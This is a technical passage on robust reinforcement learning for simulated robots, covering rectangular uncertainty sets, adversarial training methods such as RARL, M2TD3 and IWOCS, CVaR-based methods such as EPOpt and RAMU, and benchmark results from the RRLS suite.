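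Iyengar demonstrates the error with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its color. Suppose the probability of blue, b, lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The probability of "not green" is 1/3 + b, and the probability of red given "not green" is (1/3)/(1/3 + b). Their product is 1/3 for any b, as it should be with 30 red balls out of 90. A rectangular model allows b = 0.1 for the announcement and b = 0.5 for the color, so the worst-case probability of red becomes 0.433 × 0.4 = 0.173. A bet that pays 1 on red is then worth 0.173 instead of 0.333, even though the number of red balls is known.

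The robot whose corridors all share one friction coefficient has the same problem, because a set of models indexed by friction is not rectangular. A designer can still enclose that set in a rectangular one by letting friction vary separately in each state. The larger set contains every model in the original, so its worst case is never better than the original's. The resulting guarantee is valid but can be very pessimistic, and a later section covers the effects of that pessimism.

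Keeping the dependence makes the problem much harder. Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013 that, for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on all large problems. The best policy may also have to be randomized and depend on the history. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang concluded in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that only rectangular sets, of either kind, are tractable for every choice of rewards. Other structures can be tractable, but only for certain rewards.

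With s-rectangular uncertainty sets, the worst case also depends on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions, a and b, that each give a reward of either 50 or 100. A single unknown number x, between 0.1 and 0.9, is both the chance of 50 after a and the chance of 100 after b. If nature sees the action first, it sets x to 0.9 against a and to 0.1 against b, so the agent expects 55 either way. If nature must choose x without seeing the action, the agent can flip a fair coin between a and b and expect 75 whatever x is. Always taking a would still guarantee an expected reward of only 55, so randomizing raises the guarantee by 20.

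### One fixed system or a new one at every step

Rectangularity across time concerns whether nature can choose new transition probabilities when the robot returns to a state. In the dynamic model it can do so on every visit, while in the static model it must keep the one system it picked at the start. Iyengar introduced the terms dynamic and static, and Nilim and El Ghaoui call the same two cases time-varying and time-stationary.

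The choice between the static and dynamic models depends on how fast the world changes compared with how often the system revisits a state. Iyengar's example is routing through a network with uncertain delays. A driver who returns to a junction an hour later may well find different traffic, so the dynamic model is reasonable. A data packet can return to the same node before anything has changed, which suits the static model better. The static model also suits a robot's payload, which usually stays the same for a whole episode, while the dynamic model suits gusts of wind, which usually change during one.

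A stationary policy responds to a state in the same way on every visit. Iyengar proved that if the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular, such a policy has the same worst-case return whether nature fixes the transition probabilities once or can change them between visits. The policy's situation is the same on every visit, so the probabilities that lower its return most on one visit also do so on the others. A designer can therefore use the convenient equations of the dynamic model, in which nature can change the probabilities, to plan for a fixed but unknown system.

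With an (s, a)-rectangular set, memory can't improve a policy's worst-case guarantee, even if the system is fixed and a policy with memory can find out which system it is in. Fixing the worst distribution for every state-action pair gives an ordinary MDP whose optimal value equals the robust value, and no policy, with or without memory, can exceed that value in this MDP. Memory helps only if the actual system is better than the worst one.

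The conclusion is different without rectangularity. Memory helped the cart with unknown motor wiring so much because the wiring was the same everywhere on the track. A rectangular version of that problem would allow the wiring to differ for each position and command. The worst-case wiring could then make every command push the cart in the direction that earns nothing, so no policy would be guaranteed any points.

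The classical theory is simplest when memory has no effect on the guarantee, but much of the success of domain randomization on real robots relied on memory. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the use of memory as part of defining the problem, and sorts robust MDPs by how much of the history the decision maker and the adversary may each use.

### Training against an adversary: RARL and NR-MDP

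A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states for a table. Deep-learning methods replace the table with neural networks, and most of them replace the exact minimum with a second learner, the adversary. Pinto and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2017, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). It works as follows:

1. At each time step the policy sends its command to the motors, and the adversary applies an external force of limited size to the simulated robot. For a one-legged hopping robot, this might be a push on the foot.
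2. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's, so it learns to push where and when a push does the most damage.
3. For some time the program keeps the adversary fixed and trains the policy against it.
4. Then it keeps the policy fixed and trains the adversary.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4.

The limit on the adversary's force replaces the uncertainty set. A higher limit corresponds to a larger set and produces a more cautious policy. This is the dynamic model because the force can change at every step.

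*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) shows that taking turns can fail to converge even in a simple game. The policy chooses a number x to maximize y² − x² + 4xy, and the adversary chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. The policy's best reply to y is x = 2y, and the adversary's best reply to x is y = −2x. Starting from y = 1, the players choose x = 2, then y = −4, x = −8 and y = 16, and the values keep growing in size without limit. If both instead take small gradient steps at the same time, with a step size of 0.1, each round brings them about 11% closer to the solution.

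Ending each training phase early makes such overreactions less likely, but Tanabe and colleagues point out a second difficulty that remains. RARL's value estimates don't account for what the adversary is currently doing, so the environment seems to change for no reason whenever the adversary learns something.

Tessler and colleagues (2019) had the adversary disturb the robot's commands instead of its body. In their noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), the adversary chooses from the same actions as the policy, and the robot executes a weighted average of the two choices. For example, if the adversary's weight is 10%, a policy command of +1 and an adversary command of −1 combine to send the motor 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training is otherwise the same kind of two-player game.

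This adversary can reproduce some effects that are missing from the simulator. A sagging battery that reduces a motor's torque by a fifth has the same effect as the disturbed command in the example, even if the simulator doesn't model the battery. But a command disturbance has no effect on a joint without a motor, and it reproduces a slippery floor only roughly.

Both methods can also settle on a policy and adversary that small changes don't improve but that don't solve the game. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, mention two remedies from later work. One adds noise to the gradient updates, and the other trains the policy against a population of adversaries instead of one.

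### M2TD3: searching over physical parameters

Tanabe and colleagues designed their own method for the case where a simulator accepts any parameter value ξ in the uncertainty set U. They assume that ξ stays fixed during an episode, as it would for mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another. The method, M2TD3, extends an existing algorithm called TD3, which trains a policy together with a critic. An ordinary critic Q(s, a) predicts the return after taking action a in state s. Theirs also takes the parameters as an input, Q(s, a, ξ), so a single network can answer the question for a heavy robot as well as for a light one. Training goes as follows:

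1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a value of ξ and runs the simulator with it. It stores every transition together with that ξ.
2. The critic learns from stored transitions. For a step with reward r that leads to state s′, its prediction should match r + γQ(s′, π(s′), ξ).
3. The program keeps several candidates for the worst parameters, five in the standard version. For each candidate, it averages the critic's predictions over a sample of stored states. The candidate with the lowest average counts as the current worst case.
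4. One small gradient step changes the policy to raise that average. At the same time, another small step changes the candidate to lower it.

In step 4, the adversary is only a short list of numbers. The critic is differentiable in ξ, so the program can calculate which direction of change makes the parameters worse for the policy without running a new simulation.

Several candidates are necessary because the return can have more than one low point. For example, a robot may fail both when it is very light and when it is very heavy. If the only candidate is at the heavy end, training can fix the heavy case while the light case gets worse unnoticed. So when a candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst, the program replaces it with a random one. In a test on a pendulum with uncertain pole mass, reducing the candidates from five to one lowered the average worst-case return from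 822 to 577, although results varied a lot between runs.

The draws in step 1 must cover the whole set, because otherwise the critic can't identify the worst parameters. But step 3 averages over states recorded under all the drawn parameters, and a heavy robot visits different states from a light one. The average therefore matches the return under the candidate only if most recordings come from nearby parameters. Tanabe and colleagues start with uniform draws from the whole set, as in domain randomization, and gradually concentrate them around the candidates.

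The target in step 2 uses the same ξ before and after the step, so it predicts the return in one fixed system, as in the static model. An older method, M3DDPG, puts a newly chosen worst ξ into the target at every step. This corresponds to the dynamic model and prepares the policy for a robot whose mass can change in mid-stride. The candidates in the published M2TD3 algorithm don't depend on the state, so the static description by Tanabe and colleagues fits better than the one by Zouitine and colleagues, who class M2TD3 as a method for the dynamic model with an adversary that reacts to the current state.

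### IWOCS: a growing list of worst cases

Zouitine and colleagues removed the simultaneous game altogether. Their method, incremental worst-case search (IWOCS), alternates between ordinary reinforcement learning in one fixed model and a search for the model in which the current policy does worst:

1. Choose a starting model, train an optimal policy for it in the usual way, and keep the value function Q(s, a).
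2. For each state and action, take the lowest value that any stored value function assigns to it. The combined policy picks the action for which this lowest value is highest.
3. Search the whole uncertainty set for the model in which the combined policy earns the least.
4. If the return there matches the value predicted in step 2, stop. Otherwise add this model to the list, train an optimal policy for it, and go back to step 2.

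Suppose a robot can take a corner fast or slowly. Going fast has a value of 10 on a dry floor and 2 on a wet floor, while going slowly has a value of 7 on a dry floor and 6 on a wet floor. The lowest value is 2 for going fast and 6 for going slowly, so the combined policy goes slowly. If the list had included only the dry floor, the policy would have gone fast, and the search in step 3 would have found the wet floor.

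The justification is that the order of play doesn't matter for rectangular sets. The highest worst-case return that a policy can guarantee equals the lowest optimal return in any single model:

$$\max_\pi\min_T J(\pi,T)=\min_T\max_\pi J(\pi,T)$$

Here T is a model, and the policies are stationary. Nilim and El Ghaoui call this equality perfect duality. The right side involves only ordinary problems, each with one fixed model, so one can search for the model with the lowest optimal return.

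The predictions in step 2 are optimistic. Each stored value is calculated as if the policy will act perfectly for that particular model after the next action, but the combined policy must use one rule for all models, so step 4 compares the prediction with an actual return. As the list grows, the predictions never rise and never drop below the true robust value, so they must converge, though they may converge to a value that is too high. If the search returns a model already on the list, the procedure can stop early with a policy that isn't the best one.

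Zouitine and colleagues first tried IWOCS on a small grid with three corridors to a goal, where wind sometimes pushes the walker back. A parameter α, between 0 and 0.5, sets the wind strength throughout the grid. The chances of being pushed back in the three corridors are α, α³ and α⁶, or 50%, 12.5% and 1.6% at α = 0.5. IWOCS found the worst wind after two rounds and reached the same value as robust value iteration.

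The version for simulated robots can't rely on gradients to search for the worst case, so it uses an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many parameter values and concentrates on the most harmful ones. Each value function is reliable only in states that its own training covered, so the program also trains a network for each model on the list to predict the next state. If the prediction for the current state is far off, the policy ignores that model's value function. If no value function remains, it falls back on a policy trained with domain randomization.

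This check also lets the policy identify the system from a one-step memory, much as history-dependent policies do after domain randomization. A model whose predictions don't match the latest transition drops out of the minimum, so the policy no longer guards against a system it evidently isn't in. Some of the high returns reported for IWOCS may come from this identification and from the fallback policy, not only from the search for worst cases.

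None of the theory strictly covers these experiments, because the robots' mass and friction affect all states at once and so the uncertainty sets are not rectangular, as Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge. The equality between the two orders of play is therefore only a heuristic here, and the evidence for the method has to be empirical.

### What the simulator has to provide

The methods differ in how much of the uncertainty set they need to simulate, which can decide what is feasible for a given project.

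| Method | What the opponent controls | How often it can change | What training requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value iteration | Transition probabilities | Every step | A table of states with a set of distributions for each action |
| RARL | External forces | Every step | The nominal simulator, with a way to apply forces |
| NR-MDP | Part of the command | Every step | The nominal simulator |
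| M2TD3 | Simulator parameters | Once per episode | A simulator that runs at any parameters in the set |
| IWOCS | Simulator parameters | Once per episode | A simulator that runs at any parameters in the set |
| Domain randomization | No opponent; random draws | Usually once per episode | A simulator that runs at any parameters in the set |

Methods that sample the whole set simulate how a heavy or slippery robot behaves, including in states far from the nominal behavior. This requires a simulator that is accurate over the whole range, which can take a lot of work to build. It also requires many runs, because a grid with ten values per parameter has a thousand points for three parameters and ten billion for ten. A search has to skip most of these points and can miss the worst one.

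Methods that use only the nominal model avoid this work, but they have to assume what nearby models look like. RARL assumes that pushes of a certain size cover the differences, and NR-MDP assumes the same of disturbed commands. Neither assumption translates easily into a statement such as "the payload weighs between 2 and 5 kg."

Some training on the nominal model gives robustness without any adversary, through regularization. This means adding a penalty to the objective to discourage extreme solutions. The worked update from the beginning shows the connection. Nature could lower the probability of the good state by 0.2, the two next states differed in value by 10, and the discount factor was 0.9. The robust value is the nominal value minus the product of these numbers:

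$$9.1-0.9\times0.2\times10=7.3$$

Suppose the transition model can differ from the nominal one by shifting a probability of up to δ from one next state to another, and the highest-value next state has a nominal probability of at least δ. The worst-case value is then the nominal value minus γδ(V_max − V_min), where V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest values among the next states allowed. A program can subtract this penalty without searching over models.

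Derman, Geist and Mannor showed in *Twice regularized MDPs* (2021) that a regularized policy learned in one MDP is robust to an uncertainty set around that MDP. Eysenbach and Levine (2022) found a similar effect for a common bonus that rewards policies for keeping their actions random. Partly for this reason, Zouitine and colleagues chose an algorithm with that bonus to train the individual policies in IWOCS.

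Using a penalty takes much less computation than training an adversary, and ordinary algorithms need little change to use one. But the penalty's form and size determine the uncertainty set, which may not resemble the errors an engineer expects. The penalty in the example treats every shift of probability between next states as equally plausible, even shifts that no value of mass or friction could produce.

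## What lies between the average and the worst case?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. The designer picks a number α between 0 and 1, and CVaR is the average return over the worst models whose total probability is α.

### CVaR and its dual form

In the delivery robot example, Fast earns 100 on normal floors and −50 on ice, Medium earns 80 and 40, and Slow earns 45 on both. Icy floors have a probability of 0.1, so at α = 0.2 they make up half of the worst fifth of cases, and normal floors make up the other half. The CVaR is therefore 25 for Fast, 60 for Medium and 45 for Slow. Medium has the highest CVaR, although it came second on both the average and the worst case.

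CVaR also has a second description, its dual form. Suppose an opponent may change the probabilities of the models to make the average return as low as possible, but may not raise any model's probability by more than a factor 1/α. The lowest average the opponent can reach is the CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\min_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]\;:\;0\le q(\xi)\le\frac{p(\xi)}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

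Here q is any probability distribution within the limit. The opponent does best by raising the worst model's probability to its limit, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Only the worst fraction α of models then has any weight, each at 1/α times its original probability, which gives the same average as before. At α = 0.2, for example, ice can become five times as likely, which gives it a probability of one half, and Medium again gets 60.

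At α = 1, the opponent can't raise any probability. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, it can't lower any either, so CVaR is the plain average that domain randomization maximizes. As α shrinks, the opponent can raise probabilities further. Once α is no larger than the probability of the worst model, the opponent can put all the weight on that model, and CVaR equals the worst case. With continuous parameter ranges, no single value has a positive probability, so CVaR only approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

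In the robot example, when α is at least 0.1, the weight on ice is 0.1/α. Fast then has a CVaR of 100 − 15/α and Medium has 80 − 4/α, while Slow stays at 45. Slow and Medium tie at α = 4/35 (about 0.114), and Medium and Fast tie at α = 11/20 (0.55).

| α | Weight on ice | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −50 | 40 | **45** |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 25 | **60** | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 70 | **72** | 45 |
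| 0.6 | 0.17 | **75** | 73 | 45 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | **85** | 76 | 45 |

The choice of α therefore determines the policy. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 keeps Medium, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 replaces Medium with Fast and lowers the return by 90 points on every icy floor. A neural network can represent far more than three policies, so the change is usually more gradual, but α still sets how much return on ordinary models the designer will give up to improve return on bad ones.

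The switching points also match the earlier ones for the average, where Fast was best up to an 18% chance of ice and Slow was best from 87.5%. Maximizing CVaR here is the same as maximizing the average with an inflated probability of ice. This equivalence is exact only because no policy does worse on normal floors than on ice. When different policies fail on different models, the inflated probabilities depend on the policy, and there may be no single reweighted distribution that gives the same answer.

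### EPOpt: training on the worst runs

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned this objective into a training procedure for neural-network policies:

1. Draw 240 sets of simulator parameters from the assumed distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each simulator and record the return.
3. Find the cutoff that separates the lowest fraction α of the returns from the rest.
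4. Discard every run above the cutoff. At α = 0.1, 24 runs remain.
5. Improve the policy with one gradient step on the remaining runs, then go back to step 1.

Step 3 sorts single runs, but the objective uses the expected return in each model. A run can land in the worst tenth because its simulator is difficult or because of bad luck in an easy one. Suppose two models are equally likely and each gives a return of 0 or 100 with equal chance. The expected return is 50 in both, so the CVaR over models is 50 at any α, but the worst half of single runs averages 0. EPOpt is therefore somewhat more pessimistic than its stated objective. The difference was probably small for the policy that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained at α = 0.1, because its 10th-percentile return within a given simulator was close to its expected return there.

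Discarding the good runs also creates a problem for the gradient. The basic update makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed. If only bad runs remain and their returns are positive, the update reinforces the behavior that made them bad. The program therefore subtracts a predicted return, called a baseline, so that it reinforces only the runs that exceed it. Rajeswaran and colleagues fitted the baseline to the retained runs alone. Without a baseline, performance dropped quickly once they started discarding runs.

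Training at a small α from the beginning was also unstable. They suspected that an update that mostly penalizes bad runs suppresses the exploration needed to find good ones. They therefore spent the first 100 updates at α = 1, which is ordinary domain randomization, and used the intended α only for the last 100.

Their main test used a simulated one-legged hopper that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. They varied its torso mass (from 3 to 9, centered on 6), ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and tested each policy on a grid of parameter values. A return above 2,500 roughly means the hopper kept going for the whole episode without falling.

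| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, at the mean parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| α = 1 (domain randomization) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

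Most of the gain in mean return came from randomization itself. But at α = 1 the hopper still scored below 2,500 in over a quarter of the tests, compared with fewer than a tenth at α = 0.1, where the mean was 5% lower. Reducing α to 0.05 lowered the mean by another 6% and barely changed the 5th percentile. The results for α = 0.5 are lower than those for α = 1 in every column, which the objective doesn't explain, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

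A policy trained at α = 0.1 with the torso mass fixed at 6 and only the other three parameters varied still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when training also varied the mass. Learning to be robust to friction and damping evidently gave the policy some robustness to mass as well. All of these experiments were run in simulation.

### RAMU: pessimism inside the update

EPOpt needs a simulator with adjustable parameters. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted similar caution from data collected in a single environment, which could even be the real machine. Their method, RAMU, changes the temporal-difference update, the step that moves the critic's prediction toward the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. RAMU assumes a distribution μ over transition models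 at each state and action, and applies a risk measure ρ to it:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\;\rho_{P\sim\mu(s,a)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')\big]\Big)$$

If ρ is the mean, this update averages over models, and if ρ is the minimum, it is the robust Bellman update. Queeney and Benosman use coherent risk measures, which satisfy a few consistency conditions. For example, if no return gets worse, the value must not fall, and adding 10 to every return must add 10 to the value. CVaR is coherent, and every coherent measure has a dual form like the one above, as the lowest average over some set of reweighted distributions.

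In practice the program computes each training target as follows:

1. It takes a recorded transition from s to s′.
2. It makes five altered copies by stretching or shrinking the change in each coordinate by a random amount of up to 20%. If a position moved from 1.00 to 1.10, the copies end between 1.08 and 1.12.
3. It computes the ordinary target for each copy and sorts the five results.
4. It takes a weighted average, with the most weight on the lowest result.

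The experiments used a measure called the Wang transform. At the setting used, the five results, sorted from worst to best, get weights of about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the results are 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the plain mean is 7 and the weighted average is about 5. CVaR at α = 0.2 would use only the worst result, 2.

A second critic predicts the safety cost of a constrained MDP, and here the program puts the most weight on the *highest* results, so the return and the cost are each reweighted pessimistically. Queeney and Benosman prove that solving this problem exactly is equivalent to maximizing the lowest average return over a set of reweighted distributions while keeping the highest average cost over a similar set within the budget.

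RAMU reweights separately for each state and action, which makes it a rectangular method. The case it guards against can therefore combine a heavy robot in one state with a light one in the next. EPOpt avoids this because it keeps the same parameters throughout each run. RAMU's random stretches also don't correspond to physical parameters, since one copy of a transition may move the robot 20% further while its velocity changes 20% less.

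Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five simulated control tasks with safety limits, such as a cap on how often a walking robot's joints move too fast. They trained for a million steps with five random seeds, then varied one physical parameter during testing: pole length, torso length or torso density. One version of domain randomization varied that parameter during training over the middle half of the test range, and another varied a different parameter. In the adversarial method, a relative of NR-MDP, an adversary chose 5% of the actions during training to raise the cost.

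| Method | Policies within the cost budget | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training, one environment | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, plain mean | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomization, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, other parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

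Returns and costs are relative to standard safe training. Domain randomization over the right parameter earned the highest return, while RAMU had about 29% lower cost and slightly more policies within the budget (80% versus 76%). With five seeds, that difference is weak evidence of better compliance, but RAMU achieved its result without information about which parameter would vary. Without that information, domain randomization was barely better than no randomization. The adversarial method was about as safe as RAMU, but it took deliberately harmful actions during training, which would be undesirable on real hardware.

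The plain-mean version accounts for most of RAMU's improvement in compliance, 23 of the 29 percentage points. EPOpt showed something similar for the mean return. An average over models is evidently less naive about errors than it looks, and Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, give a reason. They study how to choose a learning algorithm using simulators fitted to limited data, and show that averaging over an ensemble of simulators amounts to scoring on the single fitted simulator plus a term for curvature. With one parameter, a best guess ξ̂ and a standard deviation σ, the usual second-order approximation is

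$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]\approx J(\pi,\hat\xi)+\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\xi^2}(\pi,\hat\xi)$$

Suppose σ = 0.2. A finely tuned policy with a return of 100 at the best guess and a second derivative of −1,000 averages about 80. A less sensitive policy with a return of 90 and a second derivative of −100 averages about 88. The average thus penalizes policies whose return drops sharply when the guess is slightly off, without any explicit pessimism. It doesn't help much with rare models far from the guess, where the approximation is inaccurate. A small α made the biggest difference for the hopper on those models.

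### Two softer versions of the worst case

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) keeps RAMU's single training environment but returns to a true minimum over a limited set, which contains every next-state distribution within a given optimal transport cost of the nominal one. The optimal transport cost is the smallest total cost of moving probability to turn one distribution into the other, where longer moves cost more. In the experiments, the cost of moving a next state is the squared relative error in the change from the current state, averaged over coordinates. For a single coordinate, turning a change of 0.10 into 0.12 would cost 0.04.

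The relative-entropy sets that Iyengar used don't suit a deterministic simulator. Its nominal model allows only one next state from each state and action, and relative entropy is infinite for any model that gives probability to another, so the set contains only the nominal model. An optimal transport set still includes models that lead to nearby states. Queeney and colleagues prove that the program can find the minimum by moving each recorded next state in the most harmful direction, without searching over distributions. The program uses these altered transitions only to compute targets, so the robot never experiences them. In simulated control tasks with changed conditions, Queeney and colleagues report much better safety than with standard safe training.

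Tanabe and colleagues softened their own worst-case method, M2TD3, for a different reason. M2TD3 trains the policy only against whichever of its five candidates has the lowest predicted return, so a wrong prediction spoils the training step. Their variant SoftM2TD3 trains against all five at once, weighted by how often each has recently been the worst:

$$\max_\theta\;\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_k\,\hat J(\pi_\theta,\xi_k),\qquad w_k=\text{recent frequency of }\xi_k\text{ as the worst}$$

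The five weights start out equal and the candidates are random, so early training resembles domain randomization. If one candidate is the worst nearly every time, its weight approaches 1 and the method turns into M2TD3. The designer doesn't have to set the degree of pessimism, but can't control it either. The weights depend on the search for bad parameters and not on any estimate of how likely those parameters are, so the result isn't a CVaR.

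SoftM2TD3 was meant to improve the average return while still accounting for the worst case. Across 19 simulated tasks, it had a higher average return than M2TD3 in 9 and a higher worst-case return in 9, so softening did not clearly improve either measure. Softening raised the worst-case return from 930 to 1,530 on a running robot with three uncertain parameters, but lowered it from 356 to 136 on a pendulum with uncertain pole and cart masses, though results on the pendulum varied widely between runs.

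### Samples, probabilities and the choice of α

A small α wastes data. With α = 0.1, EPOpt discards nine runs in ten. If it keeps 24 of 240 runs, the standard error of their average is about three times that of an average over 240 runs with the same spread. Collecting ten times as many runs would restore the precision, which may be practical in a fast simulator but not on a real machine. Smoother weights lose less precision. RAMU's five weights give roughly the precision of 3.3 equally weighted samples, whereas CVaR at α = 0.2 would rely on only one of the five. RAMU's altered copies also need no new simulation, and Queeney and Benosman saw no meaningful benefit from using more than five.

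The probabilities are a harder problem, because CVaR depends on estimates that the worst case does not need. In the robot example, the choice depends only on the ratio of the ice probability to α. At α = 0.2, Medium is best if the designer estimates the chance of ice at between about 3.6% and 17.5%. If the estimate is 3%, Fast is best at the same α.

The dual form offers some protection. If no model's true probability is more than 1/α times what the designer assumed, the true average return cannot be lower than the CVaR. Medium's value of 60 at α = 0.2 is thus a lower bound on its average return as long as at most half of all floors are icy, even though the estimate was one in ten. However, the factor 1/α applies to all parameters jointly. At α = 0.1 it is 10, so if the designer underestimates the probability of bad values by the same factor for each of ten independent parameters, that factor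 can be at most about 1.26. A model that the designer gave zero probability also keeps zero probability at every α. Rajeswaran and colleagues address this by updating the distribution with data from the target system.

There is no agreed way to set α. One approach is to work backward from the dual form, so that a designer who estimates the chance of ice at 10% but thinks it could be as high as 30% would choose α = 1/3, which again makes Medium the best choice. Engineers may find it easier to judge how wrong their estimates might be than to state their attitude to risk. RAMU has more settings to choose: the risk measure, its strength and the size of the random stretches. Queeney and Benosman chose the size after trying four values on two of their five tasks. Larger stretches kept the cost within budget more reliably but lowered the return. They judged this in the altered test environments,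 which a designer facing an unknown machine would not have.

The designer can also train a policy at several values of α and compare the results, which takes several times as much computation. Rajeswaran and colleagues did this for eight values on the hopper. The best mean return came at α = 1, the best 10th percentile at 0.1 and the best 5th percentile at 0.05. Someone therefore still had to decide which measure mattered most.

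## Which approach scores higher on benchmarks?

In simulated benchmarks, domain randomization usually has a higher average return than M2TD3, the method that searches for the worst physical parameters, but a lower worst-case return. The evidence for the difference in average return is stronger.

### How a comparison works

A fair comparison changes only the training objective. Experimenters build every method on the same reinforcement learning algorithm, such as TD3, with the same network size and number of simulated steps. They train each method several times from different random seeds. Then they stop all training, pick equally spaced values from each parameter's range, and run every policy at every combination. Ten values for each of three parameters gives 1,000 models. The average return in each model estimates J(π, ξ). The mean of these estimates is the policy's average score, and the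 lowest is its worst-case score.

The base algorithm can matter more than the objective. Tanabe and colleagues built their worst-case method on both TD3 and an older algorithm, DDPG, and compared each version with TD3-based domain randomization on 19 tasks. The TD3 version had a higher worst-case score than domain randomization on 13 tasks, but the DDPG version did on only 7. If they had tested only the DDPG version, they might have concluded that domain randomization is better even in the worst case.

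The worst-case score is also biased downward, because taking the minimum favors models with unlucky runs. Suppose a policy has an expected return of 1,000 in all 1,000 models, so its true worst case is 1,000, and single runs vary normally with a standard deviation of 300. With 5 runs per model, the lowest average will be around 565. With 30 runs, it will be around 820. The bias is larger for policies whose returns vary more from run to run, so it can affect the ranking. A grid can also miss a bad model that lies between its points, which makes the score too high.

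### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

Zouitine and colleagues released the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) in 2024 to standardize these tests. They compared five methods on robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Ant has four legs, HalfCheetah and Walker run or walk on two, Hopper has one, and HumanoidStandup has to get up from the floor. Each task has three uncertain parameters with wide ranges. For example, the mass of Ant's front left leg can be as high as 3.0, which is 75 times its nominal value of 0.04.

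They trained every method for 5 million steps with ten seeds, and ran five episodes per seed in each test model. Since returns on different tasks aren't comparable, they rescaled each score v:

$$\text{scaled score}=\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}|}$$

Plain TD3, trained only on the nominal model, therefore scores 0. M2TD3 scores 1 on any task where it beats plain TD3, and it did so on all five tasks by both measures. The first six columns of numbers below are worst-case scores, and the last is the score averaged over the whole grid and the five tasks.

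| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid-Standup | Walker | All tasks, worst case | All tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Plain TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NR-MDP | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −2.22 | −0.04 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

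M2TD3 has the highest worst-case score on every task except HalfCheetah, where domain randomization scores slightly higher. Domain randomization also beats RARL in the worst case on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but loses to it on Ant and HumanoidStandup. The text of the RRLS paper reverses these exceptions, but its scaled and raw scores agree with each other. RARL's average score is lower than plain TD3's on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, so on those tasks it gained some protection against the worst models by performing worse on ordinary ones.

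NR-MDP scored poorly partly because the suite tested it on changed masses and friction, whereas it trains around the nominal model against disturbed commands. On HalfCheetah, it scored about 10,990 against its own adversary but averaged 1,389 over the test grid, so learning to handle disturbed commands didn't help much with a heavier thigh or more friction.

Zouitine and colleagues suggest that domain randomization does well on HalfCheetah because the robot stays well balanced even when mass or friction changes, so it doesn't need cautious training. This is probably only part of the explanation. Plain TD3 averaged 2,351 on HalfCheetah but fell to −546 in the worst model, so mass and friction clearly matter there. The policy trained with domain randomization also lost about 64% of its average return in its worst model. But its average was 54% higher than M2TD3's, so it could lose more and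 still match M2TD3's worst-case return.

The unscaled returns of the two leading methods show how large the differences are. The number after ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | Domain randomization, worst case | M2TD3, worst case | Domain randomization, average | M2TD3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 20 ± 395 | 2,323 ± 649 | 7,501 ± 143 | 5,577 ± 317 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,211 ± 916 | 2,032 ± 410 | 6,170 ± 443 | 4,001 ± 315 |
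| Hopper | 245 ± 167 | 274 ± 132 | 1,688 ± 226 | 1,193 ± 255 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 110,940 ± 22,396 | 109,598 ± 12,992 |
| Walker | 1,318 ± 778 | 2,214 ± 1,330 | 4,611 ± 463 | 4,311 ± 878 |

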